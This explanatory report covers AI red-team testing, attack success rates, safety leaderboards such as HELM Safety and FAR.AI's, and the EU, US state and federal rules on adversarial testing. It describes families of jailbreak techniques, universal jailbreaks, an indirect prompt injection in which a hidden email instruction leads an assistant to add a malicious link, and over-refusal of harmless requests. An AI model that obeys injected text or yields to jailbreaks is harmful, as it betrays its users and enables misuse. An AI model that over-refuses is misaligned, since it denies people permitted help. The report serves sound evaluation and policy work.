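# Red-team tests and public safety leaderboards as evidence of AI model risk

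## What red-team tests measure and who uses the results

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how to make it misbehave. Most of the targets today are general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. The same model may help a novelist with a plot and summarise patient records for a hospital. The practice grew out of computer security, where organisations have long paid people to break into their own networks.

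Some organisations now compile red-team results into safety leaderboards, public tables that rank models by their results on safety tests. A company may then cite a leaderboard in a vendor risk assessment, its written judgement of the risks of relying on a supplier's product. The single percentage it cites results from many decisions about the testing, and its usefulness depends on what those decisions were.

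### One test from start to finish

A test starts with a goal, something harmful that the tester wants the model to do. The goal might be a convincing phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password. A plain request for one will often fail because most commercial models have safeguards. These include anything meant to stop harmful use, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. So the tester builds an attack, perhaps by wrapping the request in an invented story or spreading it over a long conversation. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

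The model responds. A judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether the response counts as a successful attack and records a one or a zero. The tester moves on to the next goal, and at the end works out the attack success rate:

Attack success rate = goals achieved ÷ goals tried

If a test has ten goals and the judge marks three as achieved, the rate is 30%. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 120 papers, gives essentially this formula as the classical one. The formula doesn't specify how to count repeated attempts at the same goal. If the tester makes five attempts at each of the ten goals, and six of the fifty attempts succeed across three goals, the rate is 30% by goal and 12% by attempt. A published rate therefore needs a stated rule for counting attempts, which is one of several conditions for comparing it with other rates.

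Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out the same steps formally in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack transforms a base prompt P into a new prompt P′. The target system, under particular settings, returns a response R, and the judge scores R against the original P. The settings are part of the test because a different standing instruction or a different degree of randomness in the output can change the result. The measured rate is only an estimate of the probability that attacks succeed across the whole range of goals that matter, under a correct definition of success. The ten goals represent that range, and the judge's scoring represents that definition. A measurement can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining misbehaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which one could measure very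 accurately.

Lin and colleagues describe studies whose judges look for stock phrases such as "I am sorry" and others that use a second language model as the judge. A phrase-matching judge could count a useless, rambling phishing email as a success because it contains no apology. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on their work on Microsoft's red team, that language models are better judges of simple questions but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related subjects, where the team turned to human experts.

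A model can also get an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and Lin and colleagues describe it as a common side effect of safety training. For example, a model may refuse to answer a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer program because of the verb. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without an over-refusal figure.

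### The model and the system around it

In this field, "model" means the trained network alone, and "system" means the model plus its filters, instructions, tools and monitoring. The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or uses it at work. The deployer is therefore usually responsible for a system that the developer never tested.

An attack that works on the bare model may fail against a product with a good filter, and a product may also fail through a part outside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, describe an application that processed video with an outdated software component. An attacker could upload a crafted file and potentially reach the service's internal resources. Testing the underlying model would not have revealed this flaw. The fix was to update the component and isolate it from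 the network.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer keeps on its own servers, so a good score for the hosted system does not apply to the downloaded copy.

Attacks also differ in who the attacker and the victim are. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a field, because the attacker has to find it only once. Each tester sets its own threshold for "most". In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The target is an agent, a model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user.

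Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant puts a malicious link in its summary. The user has asked for nothing harmful, so the model has no bad request to refuse. The attack works because language models struggle to tell instructions they should follow from text they should only process. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that designers must assume a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information it has been shown.

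A buyer should therefore check whether a published rate covers jailbreaks or injections. A firm running a public chatbot has good reason to look at jailbreak results. If its staff let an agent read incoming mail, the firm needs injection results, because a good jailbreak score is weak evidence that the agent resists injections.

### Finding failures and producing a number

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red teaming as a systematic process in which people look for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the two should be kept separate. A benchmark makes it easy to compare many models, but it covers only harms that somebody has already described. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can discover new harms. In one operation, the Microsoft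 team connected a jailbroken model to speech software to build an automated telephone scammer. The operation showed that this was possible but did not produce a percentage score.

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative information about weaknesses but increasingly produces success rates, which people use to claim that one system is safer than another. People also use the term loosely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, published in early 2024, Feffer and Sinha found significant open questions about what red teaming meant and its possible role in regulation. They warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater".

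Part of the difference is whether the attacks can change. Static attacks are fixed in advance, so every model faces the same ones and the results are easier to compare. Adaptive attacks change in response to the target's answers, which is closer to what a real adversary would do after a first refusal.

A discovered failure proves that the tested version of a model can fail that way under the tested settings, but one instance gives little idea of how often it does. A clean test is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a single result can move a reader's belief under a fixed testing budget. Above a certain rate of harm, a modest benchmark with no failures is strong evidence of safety, stronger than one reproduced failure is as evidence of danger. Below that rate, no fixed benchmark of practical size gives the required assurance.

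In a test of 100 independent requests, a model that fails on one request in twenty has less than a 1% chance of getting through without a failure, while a model that fails on one in a thousand has about a 90% chance. Kaur's boundary is inversely proportional to the number of requests, so ten times as many requests lower it to a tenth. This is useful for ordinary harms but gives little reassurance about rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur extends the analysis to adaptive and automated attacks, and finds that a test's value as evidence depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe model would perform on it. By that standard, an attack that breaks every model is of little use for ranking them.

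### Who wants the result, and for what

Developers want to find failures they can fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the "break-fix" cycles, repeated rounds of attack and repair, that Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. For this purpose, a detailed record of one failure may be more useful than an accurate failure rate.

A deployer wants to know whether its own product, with its own users and data, is safe enough to run. It also has money at stake. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, standard contracts for leading models typically cap the developer's liability at twelve months of fees, except for intellectual-property claims. Much of the remaining risk stays with the deployer.

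Outside testers are independent and sometimes apply a common measure across developers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, notes that large-scale testing by third parties has broad professional support but that there have been few attempts to organise it. Regulators want evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

Insurers perhaps have the hardest question to answer, because they must set a price. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists ways they manage risk, including safety standards as a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer practices, and audits. These all require seeing what the client does, but CSIS reports that insurers generally cannot see which models a client runs or whether the controls it claims to have exist. Many are instead preparing to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. US state commissioners had approved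 more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so, according to an April 2026 news report that CSIS cites. CSIS also cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted access to the strongest models and public benchmarks that are no longer useful leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

An insurer needs to estimate the expected loss, which depends on how many people attack a model, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. The attack success rate from a red-team test helps estimate only how often attacks succeed, so even a better benchmark would leave the insurer without the other two figures.

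One response is to make testing part of the insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, sells insurance for AI agents and promotes a standard called AIUC-1. The company's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that insurers can often enforce the steps a client must take to get certified. BSI, the British standards body, does part of the audit for a certificate that combines adversarial testing with a review of the client's controls.

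### How the numbers became public rankings

Early public rankings were simple. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, for example, tested models with 1,000 human-written prompts designed to draw harmful responses. The company, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had retired the leaderboard by January 2025.

In a broader attempt from Stanford University in November 2024, *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran five benchmarks on 24 models because developers reported safety tests so unevenly. They also charted which results developers or benchmark authors had already published for those models. Of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, 17 had a current result, and 13 of the 24 models had no result on any of the five benchmarks, even for an earlier version. The UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them, so outside testing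 did little to fill the gap.

The first version of HELM Safety covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception:

| Benchmark | Size in version 1.0 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions | Social bias, through multiple-choice answers |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | Refusal of plainly harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 321 prompts | Compliance with harmful requests |
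| Anthropic Red Team | 38,961 attacks | Responses to attacks from earlier red teaming |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | Over-refusal, with safe and unsafe requests side by side |

Publishing every result in one place was an improvement, but the tests were milder than their names suggest. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its harmful requests. HELM Safety sends each request directly, according to AIMS's *HarmBench* entry in a Stanford data bank, so a good score shows that a model refuses plain requests but doesn't test whether it resists jailbreaks. The Anthropic material came from people attacking a model in live conversation, but AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* entry describes HELM's version as a static bank of old transcripts.

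By version 1.17.0 the leaderboard had grown to 81 models. The data bank now marks HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team as saturated, along with the over-refusal test in AIMS's *XSTest* entry. This generally means that the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Having experts curate the test questions appeared to help, but keeping the questions secret did not.

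HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available, but the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Buyers can therefore find scores there only for older models.

HarmBench results still appear in places where people choose models. Microsoft's model catalogue ranks models on safety by their HarmBench attack success rates, with separate tables for standard harmful behaviour, harmful behaviour in context and copyright violations. In a post about these tables, Microsoft acknowledges that no single open-source benchmark covers the full range of model safety, and that most are saturated or poorly matched to the risk they are meant to measure.

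Newer rankings again use actual attacks. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched one with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Much like Stanford, it was responding to developers describing their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four leading models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest.

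## What laws, standards and buyers ask for

A ranking like FAR.AI's compares models, but someone reading a risk assessment usually wants to know whether a particular company has met a particular duty. Most of the rules and standards in use in December 2026 require companies to run tests or disclose the results. Fewer require outside testing, sometimes with exceptions. None sets a passing score for red-team tests or accepts a place on a public leaderboard as proof of compliance.

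### Adversarial testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their harms could spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (the Act's term for red teaming), as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Article 55 doesn't specify how many attacks developers must try or how many may succeed.

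The Act also leaves open who does the testing. *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. That wording would allow a developer to use only its own staff.

The results go into a technical file. Annex XI of the Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the developer to describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including results, criteria and metrics. Where applicable, the developer must also describe its arrangements for internal or external red teaming. It may base its evaluations on public protocols and tools, so the file can include a public benchmark run. The developer would still have to explain how it ran and scored the test, which a leaderboard rank alone does not show. Regulators can request this file, but buyers have no right to see it.

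### What a deployer receives

A company that builds a product on someone else's model gets a different, less detailed document. Article 53 requires the developer to give such companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which do not include red-team results. The list includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, its licence, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

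A deployer could argue that a known weakness, such as a high rate of successful prompt injections, is a limitation it needs to understand. But this argument depends on the general wording of Article 53, and a developer might reject it, so asking for the results in the contract is safer.

Since July 31, 2026, deployers that build on a model have also been able to complain to the European Commission that the model's developer has breached Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to evaluate the most advanced models. Under the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complaining company must identify itself and give reasons, with evidence where possible. Providing evidence is difficult when it is in a file that only regulators can see.

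Deployers carry much of the risk, but regulators have better access to test results. Deployers have to rely on what developers choose to publish, what outsiders have measured, and their own tests. This helps explain why leaderboards end up in vendor risk assessments.

Some deployers will eventually have their own testing duties. The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, including a requirement that they resist attempts at manipulation. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed these rules. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

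### Outside evaluators and the Code of Practice

The demand for outside testing comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show how they meet the EU AI Act. Following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who don't adopt the Code must demonstrate compliance in other ways.

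Under the Code's safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as testing it themselves. The chapter names four risks that every signatory has to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
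- harmful manipulation of people

An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer must give the evaluator adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also allow enough time. According to the chapter, 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation if it looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. It must then treat the missing evidence as a further source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

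The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference may be a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025, or one that has been through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must know the reference model well, which it automatically does if it built it. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
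- The new model scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might well qualify. The last condition is weak because it covers only differences the developer knows about or could reasonably foresee. If the smaller model has lost some resistance to jailbreaks, an outside evaluator, rather than the developer, might have discovered it.

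Of these rules, this exception comes closest to letting a score replace a duty. The score measures what a model can do, so a low result helps the developer qualify, and the developer must run the benchmarks under the Code's own rules for evaluations. First place on a jailbreak leaderboard would not be enough to qualify. A much more capable model with excellent safeguards would still need outside evaluators.

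The Code also sets a standard for the tests. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks, and testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. A fixed list of 100 prompts would be hard to defend as sufficient if the likely misuser is a patient expert. The Code still has no common pass mark, because each developer defines its own risk levels, mainly in terms of capabilities, and justifies the thresholds it chooses.

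The developer gives the resulting Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, an explanation of the scoring, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not having used any. For its most capable models, a developer must normally update the report at least every six months.

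Buyers see much less. A signatory publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details, so a buyer can't assume that the summary includes everything the AI Office received.

After release, signatories must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms could make future public rankings better informed. The chapter mentions public leaderboards, bug bounties and user feedback as examples of ways to monitor a model already on the market. A developer can therefore cite a leaderboard as part of its monitoring, but not as a substitute for the evaluations required before release.

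### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information.

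The European Commission can also test models itself, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, according to the summary in its *Article 92*. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to a model through a programming interface or to its source code. The Commission may therefore check a developer's red-team results directly, which gives the developer a practical reason to keep records that would let someone else reproduce them.

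Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office was quick to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so a buyer should check a model's release date before assuming that a full file exists.

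It is less clear how thoroughly the office can examine each file. When the Code came out, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. A Model Report is some evidence that a developer did the work, but it doesn't show that a regulator agreed with the conclusions.

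### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

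Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

New York's RAISE Act will require much the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York adds an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

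The original New York bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the amended law dropped this requirement, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. California's AI policy working group had also recommended third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither state's final law requires them.

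Both laws therefore require disclosure about outside testing, but not the testing itself. A large developer could presumably comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part. Even that would help a buyer, who could then look for independent results elsewhere.

The reports are limited evidence for ordinary purchases. According to Wiley, a developer can satisfy the New York law's duty with a system card or model card, the long technical document that often accompanies a release, and can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it records its reasons. The reports also focus on catastrophic risk, so a bank worried that its chatbot will reveal account details may find nothing relevant in them.

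### NIST guidance and federal purchasing

The best-known US federal document is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024, NIST published a companion profile for generative AI that suggests specific actions, including red teaming for weaknesses such as prompt injection.

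Developers and deployers can both use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They decide which actions suit their risks and keep their own records, and NIST issues no certificate or score. The framework is binding only when something else, such as a contract, requires a company to follow it. Its Generative AI Profile cautions that jailbreak tests may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable. For example, a model that resists every jailbreak could still give a hospital the wrong dosage.

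Federal agencies have firmer instructions when they use AI themselves. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires testing before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI, the kind that can significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests should reflect the conditions of actual use. An agency without access to the underlying model can test it by sending queries and examining the answers. Because the agency is responsible for testing, a supplier's leaderboard result may help it choose which products to test but can't replace its own test. Under Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, agencies buying language models are to obtain documents such as a model or system card.

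The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, wants to add its own clause, 552.239-7001. GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and proposed a revised version on June 17, with a narrower title about safeguarding data within large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to suppliers. GSA dropped a broad licence to use a contractor's system for any lawful government purpose, and contractors would no longer have to document trade secrets.

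The clause was still a proposal on August 3, 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. Suppliers should check the wording in each contract before treating any version as binding.

If GSA adopts the revised clause, the prime contractor, the company that signs the contract, will bear the main burden. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) groups the duties under data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. Injection tests on the contractor's own system would be relevant to data protection, since a successful injection can expose the data the clause is meant to protect. The model's rank for refusing harmful requests would be much less relevant.

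### Certificates

A buyer may also ask for a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and has a process for verifying its systems. The organisation chooses the tests and criteria that fit its own risks, so two companies could hold the same certificate while their products had very different attack success rates.

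AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents promoted by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. An online summary, AIUC-1's *Security*, lists quarterly red teaming by a third party, with attacks that include jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also lists third-party testing among the safety measures the standard covers.

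Sensiba, an audit firm that sells the certification service, says the process begins by defining the agent under assessment and reviewing how it is built. The resulting evidence covers the agent's tools and filters as well as the underlying model, so it is more relevant to a buyer of that agent than a leaderboard score for the model alone. Because testing is quarterly, the buyer can also check whether the results are recent. The certificate shows only that an auditor accepted the evidence, so a buyer still needs the test report to learn which attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded.

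There is reason to be cautious about the standard's independence, because it is the commercial initiative of a single small company, as arc42's *AIUC-1* points out. As an insurer, the company has a reason to be strict because it may have to pay for failures, but it also needs customers, which is a reason to be lenient. Which incentive is stronger will probably become clearer as certified agents build up a record of claims.

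### Supplier risk in finance

Existing rules on how banks manage suppliers also apply to AI suppliers. US banking regulators issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. They expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing a contract and to monitor it afterwards, with more effort for more critical activities. The guidance doesn't prescribe any AI test, but a red-team report can support the initial investigation, and a new jailbreak result might prompt a further review.

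The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has been binding on financial firms since January 17, 2025. Firms must assess their technology suppliers and keep a register of contracts. Contracts for critical or important functions must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. Larger or more important firms must also undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, in which skilled testers imitate real attackers against the firm's live systems. External testers must carry out at least every third test.

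If a bank uses a model in a critical function, such a test could include attacks on it. The results would be strong evidence about the bank's own system, but three years is a long time between tests when the underlying model may change several times a year.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation* notes that the draft covers dependence on third parties and concentration, the danger that many firms rely on the same supplier. Leaderboards could make concentration worse, because if every bank chose the top-ranked model, one new jailbreak could affect them all.

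### Where a leaderboard position fits

A leaderboard position doesn't prove that any of these duties has been met, because each concerns something more specific than a model's rank. Article 55 covers the developer's own evaluations, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation is run, and a federal agency's test covers one intended use. A ranking can still provide an outside check on a developer's claims. It may also help a buyer decide which products to test, or notice that a previously strong model has become vulnerable.

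Proposals to make test results more portable have not yet been adopted. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also asks governments to agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, so that one country could recognise a credible assessment from another. Microsoft would benefit because it sells AI in many countries and would have fewer tests to repeat. Buyers would also benefit, because they could rely on one assessment in several countries. For now, buyers have to match each piece of evidence to a duty themselves. The table lists the main matches as of December 2026.

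| Duty and status | Who bears it | Evidence required | What a public score can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Evaluations and red teaming, with documented methods and results | An outside check on the developer's results |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Developer, for deployers that build on the model | Technical information, with no red-team results listed | Some of the missing information about attacks |
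| EU Code of Practice; voluntary | Developers that sign | Internal and outside evaluations, with two exceptions, and a Model Report | A way to monitor the model after release |
| California SB 53; in effect | Large frontier developers | Public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | A comparison, if the score covers the same risk |
| New York RAISE Act; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Largely the same as in California | The same as in California |
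| NIST framework and generative AI profile; voluntary | Any organisation that adopts them | Its own records of risks, tests and responses | Ideas about what to test |
| Memorandum M-25-21; issued April 2025 | Federal agency using high-impact AI | Tests before deployment that reflect actual use | Help in choosing products to test |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001; still a proposal in August 2026 | Prime contractor | Data safeguards and documentation | Little, unless it measures injections against the same system |
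| ISO/IEC 42001; voluntary | Organisation seeking the certificate | An audited system for managing AI | One input to the organisation's risk assessment |
| AIUC-1; voluntary | Company seeking a certificate for its agent | Quarterly third-party attacks and a review of controls | Background on the underlying model |
| US guidance on banks' suppliers; issued June 2023 | Bank | Investigation before the contract and monitoring afterwards | A reason to look at a supplier again |
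| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act; in effect | Financial firm | Supplier assessments, audit rights for critical functions and, for some firms, penetration tests | Background for the supplier assessment |

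## Leaderboards that test whether a model helps with serious harm

Two public leaderboards launched in 2026 test whether a model will help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. For one, the research nonprofit FAR.AI searches for universal jailbreaks. The other, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines a model's responses to harmful and harmless requests into one score. A model could do well on one leaderboard and badly on the other.

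### How FAR.AI searches for jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind FAR.AI's ranking. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and forums where people share jailbreaks. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it inside a fictional document. Another 21, such as a false claim of authority, add to an attack without carrying the request. A further 17 change the form of the content, for instance by encoding it, and the remaining 6 are follow-up messages. The team rewrote most of what it found because developers tend to patch widely shared prompts.

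These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, of which FAR.AI tested 1,500. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. Both sets covered the 23 core techniques roughly equally. The random set represents an attacker who has a toolkit but no particular skill, and the expert set gives some idea of how much skill adds.

All of these attacks are static, so even the follow-up messages stay the same whatever the model answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one needs an expensive search against the live model. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The omission therefore matters most for the models at the top of the ranking.

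The attacks had 360 goals, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers would have little legitimate use, and two outside experts reviewed each one. The other half state a harmful purpose more openly. Experts agreed less about the technical questions on chemistry and explosives, some of which come close to legitimate work. But when FAR.AI asked the four models to classify all 360 goals, each model labelled or blocked every goal as harmful, except that Grok 4.5 labelled one explosives question safe.

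Running every attack on every goal against four models would have taken more than two million attempts. FAR.AI used a three-stage filter instead, applied separately to each model and field:

| Stage | Goals per field | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack that passes the third stage is a universal jailbreak in that field. The early stages probably screen out few of these, since an attack that works on three quarters of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight. An automated judge decided whether attacks succeeded, and FAR.AI found it more likely to miss a success than to report a false one.

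Because of the 75% threshold, an attack that works on 53 of the 72 goals does not count, even though a real attacker would find it very useful. A model with no universal jailbreaks may therefore still have given some harmful answers during the test.

### The July 2026 results

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, 2026 and the other three models in the week of July 13. It used the same attacks on all four, with small differences in settings.

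| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The raw counts understate the value of expertise because the expert set was half the size. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to either model, so a determined specialist could presumably do better.

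Expert and random attacks mostly did best in the same fields. The rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five fields. Random search therefore seems to be a good way to identify the fields where a model is weak, but it measures the extent of those weaknesses poorly.

Biology was an exception to the bad results. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert found none for Grok 4.5 either, whereas the older Grok 4.3 had ten. A likely reason is that both services already screen biology requests heavily. When Timm and colleagues sent the goals without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model generated anything. It blocked none of the requests about explosives, cyberattacks, or radiological and nuclear weapons, and left the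 model to refuse them. Grok's service blocked more than 80% of the biology requests. The weakness of these two products may therefore be largely due to uneven filter coverage, which is easier to fix than having no working filter.

FAR.AI's own publicity, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". The technical report supports a narrower claim, because a jailbreak counts if it clears the threshold in just one field, and none did so in biology. The narrower claim is the better one to cite in a risk assessment.

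A newer model is not necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks overall than Grok 4.3 under random search, even though it improved in biology. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had none.

### Where the $58 comes from

FAR.AI calculated the headline cost per universal jailbreak by dividing its total spending on attacks against a model, including failed ones, by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 against Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,700. The average was higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 18 jailbreaks imply a total of about $5,000.

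An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who stops at the first. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Survivors face a longer test of 103 requests, which is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is:

Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × D

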